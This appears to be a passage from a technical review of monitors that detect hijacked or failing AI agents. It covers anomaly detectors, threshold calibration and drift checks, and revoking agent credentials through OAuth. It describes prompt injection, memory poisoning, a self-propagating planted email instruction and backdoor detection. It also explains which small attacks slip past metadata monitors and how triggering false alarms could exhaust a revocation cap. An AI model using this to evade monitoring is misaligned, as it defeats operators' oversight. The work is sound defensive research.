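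The card's figures are also inconsistent. Catching 8 of 15 attacks with no false alarms gives an F1 of 0.70, whereas 0.57 corresponds to 6 of 15. The full pipeline's 75% on layer 2 is impossible with seven scenarios. The card reports a false-positive rate of 0% but doesn't give the number of clean test sessions. Even with 100 clean sessions, the true rate could be as high as 3% by the rule of three.

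Another problem is that Gordon's account of its random forest seems inconsistent. Unlike Isolation Forest, a random forest is a supervised method, in which many decision trees learn from labelled examples of each class and then vote. Gordon states that it trained the model on 500 clean sessions and no attacks. But its sample code reads a fraud probability from the second of two classes, and the card ranks features by how well they separate the classes. A forest trained only on clean sessions would have one class and nothing to separate. Gordon may have generated artificial abnormal sessions as the second class, but the card doesn't mention any. The F1 of 0.64 is therefore weak evidence for what a monitor can learn from clean sessions.

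The company also reports that its detector caught all six attacks from testers who hadn't seen its code, but with so few attacks, its true recall could be as low as about 61%. Usefully, the detector scores the session again after every call, and Gordon says it caught the vendor sweep at the fourth lookup, before any payment.

### Isolation Forest on failures and other attacks

#### Runs with loops and errors

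Isolation Forest had its highest recall on ordinary failures, many of which add steps to a run. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used recorded traces from two multi-agent systems, a stock market assistant and a research and writing assistant. The study extracted 16 features per trace, including the number of steps and tools, the latency and the amount of text the language model processed. After training on normal traces only, Isolation Forest caught 97% of the anomalous traces from the stock assistant and 92% from the writing assistant.

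The false-positive rates were high. The published precision and test-set sizes imply that about 63 of 271 normal stock traces (23%) and 8 of 49 normal writing traces (16%) were flagged. Precision was still 87% and 91%, respectively, because more than 60% of the traces were anomalous. If one session in 1,000 were bad, only about 0.4% of the sessions flagged by the stock assistant's monitor would be bad.

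The labels also made the task easier. Pathak and colleagues called a trace anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path an expert had set, or used any agent or tool more than once. About half of the anomalous stock traces repeated an agent or tool, which a detector can nearly determine by comparing the total number of steps with the number of distinct steps. Under the repetition rule, the support agent's ticket about three orders would count as anomalous.

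Most of the anomalies that two other methods missed in this experiment were short runs that took a wrong path without a loop or error. XGBoost, a supervised method that builds decision trees one after another, missed 13 anomalous stock traces. Support vector data description (SVDD), which draws a boundary around normal data, missed the same 13 and three more. The feature values of these runs looked normal, so a different method would probably not have helped.

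SVDD reduced the false-positive rate on the stock traces to about 3%, with a recall of 96%. On the writing assistant, its false-positive rate was about 24%, higher than Isolation Forest's. The researchers chose each method's settings using a validation set, which seems to have included labelled anomalies. An operator without known bad sessions couldn't choose settings this way.

#### Wrong answers inside normal steps

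The result was much worse on a newer benchmark, *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), in which teams of agents solved escape-room puzzles built from small tasks, such as answering a maths question or adjusting an instrument. A program checked every action against the correct answer, and nearly 20% of the 17,180 actions in the evaluation were wrong.

Isolation Forest reached an AUROC of 0.543, compared with 0.494 for random scores and 0.878 for XGBoost with full labels. A wrong sum takes about as long and uses about as many words as a correct one, so latency and text length are weak indicators of such errors.

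The choice of features may have made the results worse. Ma and colleagues described each action with about a dozen statistics on latency and text length, plus a sentence embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Isolation Forest picks a feature at random for each cut, so if it received all of them, about 97% of its cuts would have used the embedding. Latency and text length would then have had little influence on the score.

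Its training data also contained wrong actions. A one-class SVM trained only on correct actions did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.600. Labels helped far more. The best method with labels for 5% of the anomalies reached 0.803.

#### Inserted steps and deceptive screens

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested Isolation Forest on text alone. The data were plans, which list the steps an agent intends to take. GPT-5 created 836 bad plans by inserting one to three wrong steps into good ones. In one, the agent closes the music app between two music searches. Advani averaged the embeddings of each plan's steps and gave the result to several unsupervised methods.

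Isolation Forest had a precision of 43%, a recall of 70% and an F1 of 0.53. Flagging every plan would have given an F1 of 0.63, since about 46% of the test plans were bad. Advani attributes the low score to averaging over a plan's steps, because one wrong step in a ten-step plan contributes only a tenth of the average. None of the standard unsupervised methods had an F1 above 0.69.

Advani's own neural network reads the steps in order and compares them with the task. It reached an F1 of 0.92 on the same kind of test. Advani trained it on good plans but used GPT-5's anomalies to choose the threshold. On two outside collections, it caught 86% of 3,802 attacked runs and 92% of 184 failed ones. Neither collection included normal runs, so a false-positive rate can't be calculated from these tests.

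*AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) studied attacks on screens that an agent generates for its user. A malicious screen might have a "View invoice" button that deletes an account. Of the 4,000 samples, 1,000 were malicious. The samples were computer-generated screen descriptions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about tool calls.

Isolation Forest caught 87 of 200 malicious screens and wrongly flagged about 28 of 600 benign ones. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data, caught 147 and wrongly flagged 39. The autoencoder had an advantage because it trained only on benign screens, while a quarter of Isolation Forest's training data was malicious. A tree built from a sample of 256 screens would have included about 64 malicious ones, enough for similar attacks to mask one another.

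Attacks that changed only a button or two were the hardest for the detectors to catch, and those that added many extra layers to the screen were the easiest.

#### The error rates side by side

This table gives Isolation Forest's recall and false-positive rate in each test. Except for Gordon's, the false-positive rates follow from other published figures.

| Test | What counted as bad | Recall | False-positive rate |
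|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | attacks on payment agents | about 53% | 0% |
| Pathak and colleagues, stock assistant | loops, errors and wrong paths | 97% | 23% |
| Pathak and colleagues, writing assistant | loops, errors and wrong paths | 92% | 16% |
| Ma and colleagues | wrong actions | 28% | 16% |
| Advani | inserted steps | 70% | 78% |
| Uddin and Hajira | deceptive screens | 44% | 5% |

If one case in 1,000 were bad, precision would be below 1% in every row except Gordon's, where it can't be calculated because the number of clean sessions is unknown. Operators could choose stricter thresholds, but these results don't show how much recall would remain at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

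### Metadata against content

In the most careful comparison so far of metadata and content features on agent attacks, Zavrak found that the text of calls helps supervised detectors. The poor results with embeddings are therefore not enough reason for monitors to ignore that text.

The main dataset was RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 80 tasks such as managing files, setting alarms and searching the web. Zavrak used 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. The attacker changed both a tool's arguments and its results in 82% of the attacks, only the results in 11%, and only the arguments in 7%.

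Zavrak first trained GraphSAGE, a neural network that works on graphs. Each tool call was a point in the graph, with links between consecutive calls and between calls where one passed data to the other. The network's AUROC was 0.640 with metadata features and 0.917 with embeddings of the arguments and responses.

The graph contributed little. A network without links reached 0.896, and XGBoost on a session's pooled embeddings reached 0.975. Most of the attacks changed the content of calls but not the choice or order of tools, so most of the signal was in the text.

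Zavrak's metadata didn't include call rate, timing or error rate, so the result doesn't show that a monitor with those features would fail. The 0.640 figure is also uncertain. It has a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs, and Zavrak's tables list it under two different network designs. The gap between 0.640 and 0.917 is still too large for this uncertainty to explain.

Content features also had trouble detecting small changes. In one run, GraphSAGE caught 87% of the attacks that changed both arguments and results and 82% of those that changed only results, but only 36.8% (21 of 57 sessions) of those that changed only arguments. Such an attack might replace one file path with another that looks equally normal, or make the support agent look up order 5521 instead of 5520.

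The results may also be too good because the benign sessions came from eight language models, while all the attacks targeted one, glm-4-flash. A classifier could partly learn to recognise that model's writing style. Zavrak found that the metadata didn't reveal the model (AUROC 0.41), but acknowledges that the text still might.

On ATBench, a collection of 502 safe and 497 unsafe sessions, the best detector reached an AUROC of only 0.784. Half of these sessions had no more than two or three tool calls, and Zavrak considers the attacks in them subtler.

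All of Zavrak's detectors learned from labelled attacks. They scored only completed sessions, so they could help an investigator find attacked sessions but couldn't have stopped an attack in progress. If one session in 1,000 were attacked, XGBoost's recall of 0.927 and false-positive rate of 0.071 would give a precision of about 1.3%.

Zavrak also tried to reduce the need for labels by training a network on benign sessions alone and then refining it with some labelled ones, but this didn't help. With 5% of the labels, the network reached an AUROC of 0.556, compared with 0.707 for one that skipped the benign-only stage. A network that learned directly from 10% of the labels reached 0.800, so labelling a few hundred sessions would give an operator a fairly good classifier, provided enough of them were real attacks. Zavrak didn't test Isolation Forest.

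### Tests that share tasks with the training data

Zavrak's experiment also shows how easily a test can exaggerate a detector's accuracy. Researchers usually divide sessions at random into training and test sets, so the same task appears in both. Zavrak instead put 70% of the tasks in the training set, 10% in a validation set and 20% in the test set, with no task in more than one.

| Features | AUROC, random split | AUROC, separate tasks | Inflation |
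|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 25.8 points |
| Content | 0.992 | 0.891 | 10.1 points |

These figures come from another graph network, so the content score is slightly lower than GraphSAGE's 0.917.

The inflation occurs because different tasks use different tools. If most of the training sessions that set an alarm happen to be attacks, a classifier can learn to flag sessions that set alarms. This works on a test set with the same tasks but fails on new tasks. The inflation is greater for metadata because the tool names reveal so much about the task.

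Several other benchmarks have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues split individual actions at random, so actions from the same run could end up in both sets. Uddin and Hajira made each malicious screen by altering a benign one and then split the screens at random, so an original and its altered copy could end up in different sets.

Pathak and colleagues combined 525 user prompts with three system prompts and three language models, which gives 4,725 traces, matching the total of their class counts. Each user prompt therefore occurs about nine times, and they don't mention keeping its traces together.

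Isolation Forest trains without labels, so it can't memorise which tasks are attacks. But its false-positive rate can still be lower when training and test sessions share a task, because a benign test session looks less unusual if the forest has trained on similar ones.

Whether this matters depends on the agent. The support agent handles the same few kinds of tickets every day, so a test on familiar tasks is reasonable. Its operator should still test on sessions recorded later than the training sessions, because the monitor will have to work on future traffic. A general assistant gets new kinds of requests all the time, so a test on tasks kept separate from the training data is much more realistic.

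### Monitors that learn from normal runs

Two other approaches learn what is normal without labelled attacks, as Isolation Forest can, but pay more attention to the order of events.

#### Following a run step by step

Dubey's CUSUM monitor, trained on healthy runs, can raise an alarm during a run and scores each step in about 0.2 milliseconds. Dubey designed it for ordinary failures.

The best-known result, Dubey's detection of 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget, comes from a simulator that wrote the monitor's input data directly, without a language model. Dubey explains this in the full paper, but the abstract's wording suggests that the result comes from 2,823 recorded agent runs. Dubey describes the simulator part as a study of how the detectors work and bases no claims about deployment on it.

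On real runs with deliberately injected failures, detection varied widely by type:

| Injected failure | Detection rate across datasets |
|---|---|
| Loops | 48% to 100% |
| Cascading tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of five datasets |
| Malformed tool results | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document returned | 0% to 20% |

In a separate comparison using naturally occurring failures, the monitor detected 54% of the failures and wrongly flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%).

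Dubey also applied the method to two collections from other groups. On AFTraj-2K, the monitor caught only 4.8% of failures with a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, a weakness not apparent from the AUROC of 0.745 alone. Most failed runs ended within three steps of the first mistake, which left CUSUM too little time to detect the failure.

On ATBench, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of unsafe runs. It caught 51% of those in which the agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. The AUROC is close to that of Zavrak's best supervised detector on ATBench, but the comparison is rough because Dubey kept only the 604 runs with at least four steps.

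Some of Dubey's original features came from the text of each step. Adding more text features, such as whether a result is relevant to the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 27% to 58%. Dubey's comparison includes several rival methods, but not Isolation Forest.

Simple checks did better than the monitor on the failures they covered. One recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of the failures that arose on their own and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs. A third check tested whether each result had a form the tool could produce. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs, so by the rule of three its false-positive rate was probably below 0.2%.

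That is much better evidence for automatic action than any of the anomaly detectors provide. However, someone has to write the checks for each task, and each check covers only certain failures. The third check caught 46% of injected cases of corrupted context and 44% of loops, but none of the other injected failures.

Dubey then used the alarms to correct runs instead of ending them. The system returned the agent to an earlier step, reported which check had failed, and let it continue. This rescued 45% of the failed runs, compared with 16% when the agent retried without that information. The method suits an agent that has made a mistake better than one that has been hijacked, which might repeat the attack.

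#### Rules about order and meaning

*TraceAegis* describes a detector that learns rules from normal traces. It learns the usual order of tool calls, then uses a language model to summarise the conditions for each sequence. For a clinic's agent, one rule might be that the agent sends patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. A new trace triggers an alarm if its order of calls is unfamiliar or if it doesn't meet the conditions for that sequence.

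Researchers from the National University of Singapore and Ant Group generated 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing. The abnormal traces included both attacks and faulty tool results. The best version of the detector had an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for purchasing. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 benign clinic traces (3%) and 18 of 300 benign purchasing traces (6%).

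For the clinic, the best version caught 141 of 150 traces with a new and malicious order of calls. It also caught 148 of 150 in which the order was familiar but the details were wrong, such as sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. A monitor that checked only tool names would have missed all of the second kind.

The method needs no labelled attacks, but its training traces must be known to be normal. Both agents follow a fixed workflow, which makes rules about order easier to learn than they would be for a general assistant. The researchers compared the method only with language models acting as judges, which it beat, and not with Isolation Forest.

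In a test at a technology company, the detector flagged 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that an internal team had created on purpose. The paper gives no false-positive rate for this test, so it doesn't show how often the detector would interrupt normal work.

### Why the results disagree

These experiments differ most in what the attacks and failures changed. An attack that makes the support agent export 400 orders changes its call rate, its tool mix and the amount of data it reads. Isolation Forest can detect this from metadata, as it did with some of Gordon's payment attacks and most of the failures in Pathak and colleagues' data. All of these features stay the same when an attack changes one order number. RAS-Eval contains many attacks like this, which explains why Zavrak's detectors did so poorly without content.

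Ordinary failures vary in the same way. Loops add calls, but a wrong document changes only the content of a result. Naagarajan and Streif point out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run because the remaining steps look like ordinary text and tool use.

Even a change in the order of calls can be ambiguous. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in an agent's long-term memory, and the agent later retrieves it and emails data to an outside address. A rule that flags every email sent after a memory lookup could catch this, but it would also flag an agent that legitimately looks up a customer's preferences and then writes to that customer. The rule would miss the attack if the application inserts memories into the prompt itself, because no lookup would appear in the trace.

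Labels probably explain much of why content helped Zavrak so much and Isolation Forest so little. Embeddings mostly reflect the subject of a text, so a benign session about an unusual subject can lie further from the baseline than an attack involving a common one. Isolation Forest scores both by how isolated they are, whereas XGBoost can learn from labelled attacks which differences matter and ignore the rest.

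*TraceAegis* suggests that labelled attacks aren't the only solution. Its rules check whether an action fits the request by comparing the content of one call with that of another, for example the symptom with the department. An operator could give Isolation Forest similar information through a feature such as whether the support agent looked up the order mentioned in the ticket. That feature would hardly ever vary in clean training data, though, so a fixed rule would be more reliable.

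A monitor that looks for deviations from a baseline doesn't flag harmful activity that stays within the baseline, whichever detection method it uses.

One useful experiment would be to train Isolation Forest on RAS-Eval's benign sessions, once with metadata including call rates and timing and once with content, and test each version on separate tasks. RAS-Eval is public, so other researchers could run most of this experiment, but it has only 605 benign sessions for both training and testing. Even if none of the 605 were flagged, the rule of three would only show that the false-positive rate is below about 0.5%.

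## Experiments on whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate

A threshold set on yesterday's benign sessions should flag about the intended share of today's benign sessions if both come from the same unchanging source. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) reports this result on four public datasets with few features, none of them from AI agents. Thresholds meant to flag 1% of normal cases flagged between 0.96% and 1.14% of new ones. On two datasets with many more features, the rate exceeded the target because the detector modelled normal data less accurately.

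A working agent's sessions rarely stay the same for long. In experiments where something changed between calibrating a threshold and using it, the threshold often flagged far more benign cases than intended.

### New prompts, requests and tasks

One of these experiments used Isolation Forest, but on single prompts instead of agent sessions. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model ignore its safety rules. One detector, MTK, compares the model's internal representation of a prompt with those of 1,600 example prompts, and an Isolation Forest scores the result. The researchers used 200 ordinary prompts from a curated collection to set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the language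 model.

This gap is too large to be due to chance, because a threshold set on 200 prompts would seldom flag more than about 8% of new prompts from the same source. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate closer to the target, but the detectors then missed many attacks of certain kinds. An operator who calibrates on tidy test tickets and then deploys on real ones takes a similar risk.

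In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) found the same problem with agents that answer email. The detector, DonkeyRail, measures how much a reply's text overlaps with the records the agent has read, because an instruction that spreads from agent to agent may reappear in each reply. Xiao planted an instruction to add seven to a ticket number and pass the instruction on. A reply counted as spreading it if the next two agents both obeyed.

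The benign replies came from four tasks in equal numbers: acknowledging a message, quoting a record, paraphrasing one, and reusing one as a template. Xiao set a threshold that allowed at most three alarms among 192 calibration replies, then tested it on 192 replies to differently worded requests:

| Model writing the replies | Threshold | Alarms on calibration replies | Alarms on new benign replies | Spreading replies caught |
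|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | default | not applicable | 70 (36.5%) | 11 of 19 |
| gpt-6-luna | calibrated | 0 | 15 (7.81%) | 1 of 19 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | default | not applicable | 98 (51.0%) | none to catch |
| gpt-6.1-sol | calibrated | 0 | 69 (35.94%) | none to catch |

If the 192 calibration replies were independent, zero alarms would put the true rate below about 1.6%. But they came from 24 request templates, and replies to the same template resemble one another. Counting each template as one case gives an upper limit of about 12%. Luna's 7.81% is within that limit, so the small calibration set might account for it, but Sol's 35.94% is far above it. Xiao changed both the wording of the requests and the format of the records, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

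In an earlier version, the calibration and test replies used the same three request templates. Because the work hadn't changed, the false-positive rate held, with no false alarms on 192 new replies. But the calibrated threshold was too strict to be useful, and caught none of 13 spreading replies.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read an agent's activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt set off the monitor. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0%. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold meant to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained unsafe behaviour.

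Gao used the same reasoning as the rule of three to calculate that an operator needs at least 59 independent benign cases to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%. Another of Gao's tests had only 23 benign cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

### A threshold from successful runs

Naagarajan and Streif applied a baseline to complete agent runs, using their benchmark, SILENT-Bench. In the main test, a Llama-3.1-8B agent served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. A program checked the final state of the database to determine whether each run had succeeded. Most failures were silent. For example, an agent might look up a customer's details and politely hand over to a human without changing the reservation. None of the runs involved an attacker, so the results concern only failures.

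The monitor learns from successful runs alone. It records the agent's *d* activations just before each action (*d* is 4,096 for this model) and computes the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the successful runs. It then scores each step of a new run:

z = √(average over all *d* activations of ((value − mean) / standard deviation)²)

If every activation lies two standard deviations from its mean, the step scores 2. A run's score is the highest score among its steps, and the monitor flags the run if that score exceeds the 90th percentile for successful runs. This method requires access to the model's internals, which providers of hosted models usually don't give.

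On 660 runs, of which 64 succeeded, the activations had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting steps. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.708 to 0.857 and 0.652 to 0.777), so the advantage is uncertain. Counting steps needs no access to the model, but its AUROC was much lower for the shop (0.585) than for the airline (0.769). In a separate pooled set of runs, the activations had an AUROC of only 0.624 for failures without a tool error.

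#### An out-of-date reference

Naagarajan and Streif also tested what happens when the agent changes but the reference doesn't. The original airline agent always chose the most likely next word. The changed agent chose its words partly at random, and the researchers recorded 150 new runs with it:

| Agent | Successful runs used as the reference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | original agent's | 0.818 |
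| Changed | original agent's | 0.793 |
| Changed | changed agent's | 0.814 |

Using the old reference lowered AUROC only slightly here, but the change was mild because the model, prompt and tools stayed the same. AUROC also measures only how well the scores rank runs. If a change raised every run's score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same even if every successful run now exceeded the old threshold. The study doesn't report the share of the changed agent's successful runs that the old threshold flagged, which is needed to tell whether the threshold kept its false-positive rate.

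#### Precision when few runs fail

For thresholds, Naagarajan and Streif used a smaller set of 165 runs with 21 successes. They also tested a combined score that added tool errors and the distance of the run's text from that of successful runs. In this table, the precision figures are for the combined score, and those in the last row follow from the same formula as the others:

| Target false-positive rate | Recall, activations | Recall, combined | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
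|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47% | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| 10% | 56% | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 67% | 71% | 16% | 3% |

Even these figures assume that the threshold keeps its false-positive rate on new runs. The published results imply that the combined score flagged two of the 21 successful runs at the 10% setting, and those same runs were used to set the threshold. That count is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 27%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 11% if 5% of runs failed.

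### Calibrating what the monitor actually measures

A threshold can also fail when the agent hasn't changed, if the operator calibrates it on a slightly different quantity from the one the monitor checks. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) demonstrates this with a monitor for gradual changes in an agent's written reasoning. The monitor turns the reasoning from each run into an embedding, then measures the distance between the average embedding of 500 approved runs and that of the latest 100 runs.

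A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 approved runs into two halves many times, measure the distance between the halves each time, and take the 95th percentile. This threshold is too low for comparing the 500 runs with 100 new ones, because averages of 100 runs vary more than averages of 250. The expected distance due to chance is proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs in the two averages. This is 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves and 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the new runs, so an unchanged agent typically appears 50% further from its baseline than the halves are from each other.

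For a single feature, this mismatch would raise a 5% false-positive rate to about 11%. The effect is much larger for the simulation's 128-number embedding, because random differences average out across the numbers. The distance then varies little between comparisons, so a typical increase of 50% pushes it over the threshold nearly every time. In the simulation, the half-split threshold flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest-risk tier, despite a target of 5%.

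Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj correct this with a matched bootstrap, which uses the same sample sizes in calibration as in production:

1. Draw 500 runs at random from the approved runs, allowing repeats, and average their embeddings.
2. Draw another 100 in the same way and average those.
3. Record the distance between the two averages.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances.

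With this threshold, the simulated monitor flagged none of ten unchanged agents and all seven whose behaviour the researchers had altered. The correction follows from the mathematics, but the simulation is weak evidence that the monitor would work in practice. It used artificial vectors and large alterations, and finding no false alarms among ten agents only shows that the true false-positive rate is below about 26%. The method also assumes that new runs resemble the approved ones, so it doesn't protect against the changes in requests that Xiao tested.

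An operator using Isolation Forest can easily make the same mistake by setting the threshold on scores for whole sessions and then having the monitor score one-minute windows, which vary more. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports a related failure in a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance. When thresholds were calibrated on separate time windows for a target false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor raised alarms on up to 14.0% of the windows from normal machines. Calibrating on each machine's whole record reduced this to between 2.1% and 3.4%, as long as the machines in use resembled those in the calibration set. This supports the earlier advice to calibrate on whole sessions.

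### Checking for drift every day

Since changes in the data can invalidate a threshold, an operator may want a second detector that compares each day's sessions with the calibration set and reports drift. This detector can raise false alarms too. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five such detectors for 30 simulated days on census records that didn't drift. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm, by the number of records per day:

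| Detector | 50 records | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (PSI) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Least-squares density difference (LSDD) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

PSI sorts a feature's values into ten bins and sums (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*) over them, where *p* and *q* are the new and old shares in each bin. The usual alarm level is 0.2. With *n* new records and a large reference set, PSI averages about 9/*n* even when the feature's distribution hasn't changed. That average is 0.045 for 200 records. For 50 records it is 0.18, high enough that at least one of 14 features is likely to exceed 0.2 by chance. The support agent has more than enough sessions for PSI, but an agent that runs 50 times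 a day would constantly trigger false alarms.

A detector that raises few false alarms can still miss real changes. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the change on 90% of the drift days and MMD detected it on none.

When a detector tests each feature separately, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the tests, as *agentnorm* does among its detectors. If the total is 5%, each of 14 features gets about 0.36%. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. If a test statistic follows a normal curve and a real change moves it by three standard deviations, an uncorrected two-sided test detects the change 85% of the time and a corrected one about 53% of the time.

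Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms and also reduced detection, but the published tables show neither effect. They list identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction, and they give no detection rates with it. Without a correction, 14 independent tests at 5% each would raise an alarm on about half of all days, far more than the KS test did, so the "standard" results may already include one. The paper also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

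Repeated checks need their own correction, as the earlier simulation for *agentnorm* showed. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test on a moving window raised a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A test designed for repeated checks raised a false alarm on 3%.

### Four precautions for automatic revocation

Only recalibrating the threshold after a change of model has direct experimental support. The evidence for setting separate thresholds by task is indirect. Running a trial without enforcement and capping revocations are based on engineering judgement.

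#### Recalibrate after a change of model or tools

Dubey's monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs after the model was changed, but worked again once recalibrated. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) also found that detectors trained to find agents with hidden malicious behaviour did worse when the model changed. Their accuracy averaged 92.7% on traces from the language model used in training, but only 49.2%, no better than guessing, on traces from other models.

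*OpenClawBench* (2026) is a counterexample. It trained a language model to detect anomalies using labelled runs from five agent models. The detector had an F1 of 0.767 on a sixth, compared with 0.793 when trained on all six. Training on several models may therefore make a detector more robust, but this requires labelled anomalies. An Isolation Forest trained on one agent's metadata does not have this benefit.

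None of these experiments changed only the agent's tools. The closest evidence is that *agentnorm* raised false alarms on an agent whose tools it hadn't seen. Recalibrating after a tool change is therefore a reasonable precaution, but researchers haven't yet tested it directly.

Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent after any change of model until it has a new baseline. This is safe, but the agent loses a lot of working time if the provider updates the model often. Alternatively, the agent could continue with fewer permissions while the monitor only reports alarms.

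The new baseline needs less data than the new threshold. When Naagarajan and Streif reduced their reference set from 21 successful runs to five, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. It also barely changed when up to 30% of the reference runs were undetected failures. However, five runs are too few to set a revocation threshold, because even a target false-positive rate of 5% requires 59 runs.

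#### Use separate thresholds for different tasks

A single threshold can meet its target false-positive rate overall and still exceed it for one kind of session. Suppose the support agent's monitor wrongly revokes 10 of 100,000 sessions a day, which meets the target, but all 10 are among the 2,000 that handle refunds. The false-positive rate is 0.01% overall and 0.5% for refund sessions.

Xiao found uneven rates at the default threshold, where DonkeyRail flagged none of Luna's 48 acknowledgements but 37 of its 48 quotations. Neither Xiao nor Naagarajan and Streif tested whether separate thresholds would help.

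Setting a separate threshold for each task also takes more data. With a target false-positive rate of 0.01%, each task would need at least 9,999 calibration sessions, or five days of refund sessions. Tasks too rare to reach that number could go to human review instead of automatic revocation.

#### Run a trial without enforcement

In a trial, the monitor scores live sessions and records which ones it would have revoked, but doesn't revoke them. The failures on real users' prompts and new email requests are a good reason to run a trial, although none of these experiments compared deployments with and without one.

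For the support agent, a week at a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce about 70 false alarms, give or take 16. A true rate of 0.03% would produce about 210, so a week would be long enough to distinguish the two rates easily. Investigators would have to check the alarms, because some may be real attacks that the monitor has let continue. A week is too short to include the quarter-end batch job, which could stay under human review until it has run during a trial.

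#### Cap revocations per hour

A cap on the number of automatic revocations per hour limits the damage if the threshold suddenly fails. In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 0.01% led to about 14 revocations a day, four of them correct. If revocations occur independently, there should be more than five in one hour only about once every three or four years. If a model update made the monitor flag 75% of sessions, it would revoke about 3,100 an hour without a cap. A cap of five per hour would stop it within about six seconds.

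The size of the cap is a judgement. An attacker who can trigger five false alarms could reach the cap and then act freely for the rest of the hour. Reaching it should therefore alert a person immediately, and the operator could require approval for the agent's most dangerous tools until someone has found the cause.

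## What revoking a session does, and tests of automatic revocation

Revoking a session removes the agent's authority to act. AWS lists stopping the agent's process without revoking its credentials as a common mistake, because the agent can restart with the same identity and permissions. Many servers restart a crashed program automatically, so the support agent could be running again within seconds.

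Stopping the process also doesn't stop a thief who has copied the agent's database key to another machine. Revoking the key blocks both the agent and the thief from the database, but the agent's program keeps running with customer records in memory. The program may also hold other credentials, and agents often try another route after an error. An operator who suspects a hijacking therefore needs to stop the process and revoke every credential the agent holds. For the support agent, these might be a key to the order database and a token for an outside email service.

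### Access tokens and refresh tokens

Many tools accept tokens that an authorization server issues under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access to a service. The agent's application sends an access token with each request. Access tokens typically expire within minutes or hours, and a refresh token lets the application get new ones without asking the user again.

Revoking only the access token may achieve little, because the agent can use its refresh token to get another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If a server supports both, revoking a refresh token should also invalidate the access tokens from the same grant of permission. A server doesn't have to invalidate the refresh token when an access token is revoked, so a monitor should revoke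 the refresh token.

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the type of access token. Some tokens are only reference numbers, and the tool has to check with the authorization server to find out what each one permits. The server can reject a revoked token the next time the agent uses it. Self-contained tokens carry their own permissions and expiry time, usually with a digital signature that the tool can check by itself. The tool doesn't contact the server, so it keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires.

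The standard has two other features that matter for automatic revocation:

- The server accepts a revocation request only from the client to which it issued the token. A separate monitor would have to go through the agent's application, which may itself be compromised, or use an administrative function of the server. Lodderstedt and colleagues do allow servers to invalidate tokens on their own in response to a threat.
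- The server returns the same success code for an invalid token as for a revoked one. A monitor that sends the wrong string by mistake will therefore appear to have succeeded. It should confirm the revocation by checking that the tools now refuse the agent's calls.

A tool can also send a token to the server to check whether it is active, using a method that Richer (2015) standardised in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*. If the tool checks on every request, revocation takes effect almost immediately. Many tools would store the result for a while to save traffic, and a revoked token can keep working during that time. Richer suggests that highly sensitive systems turn this caching off.

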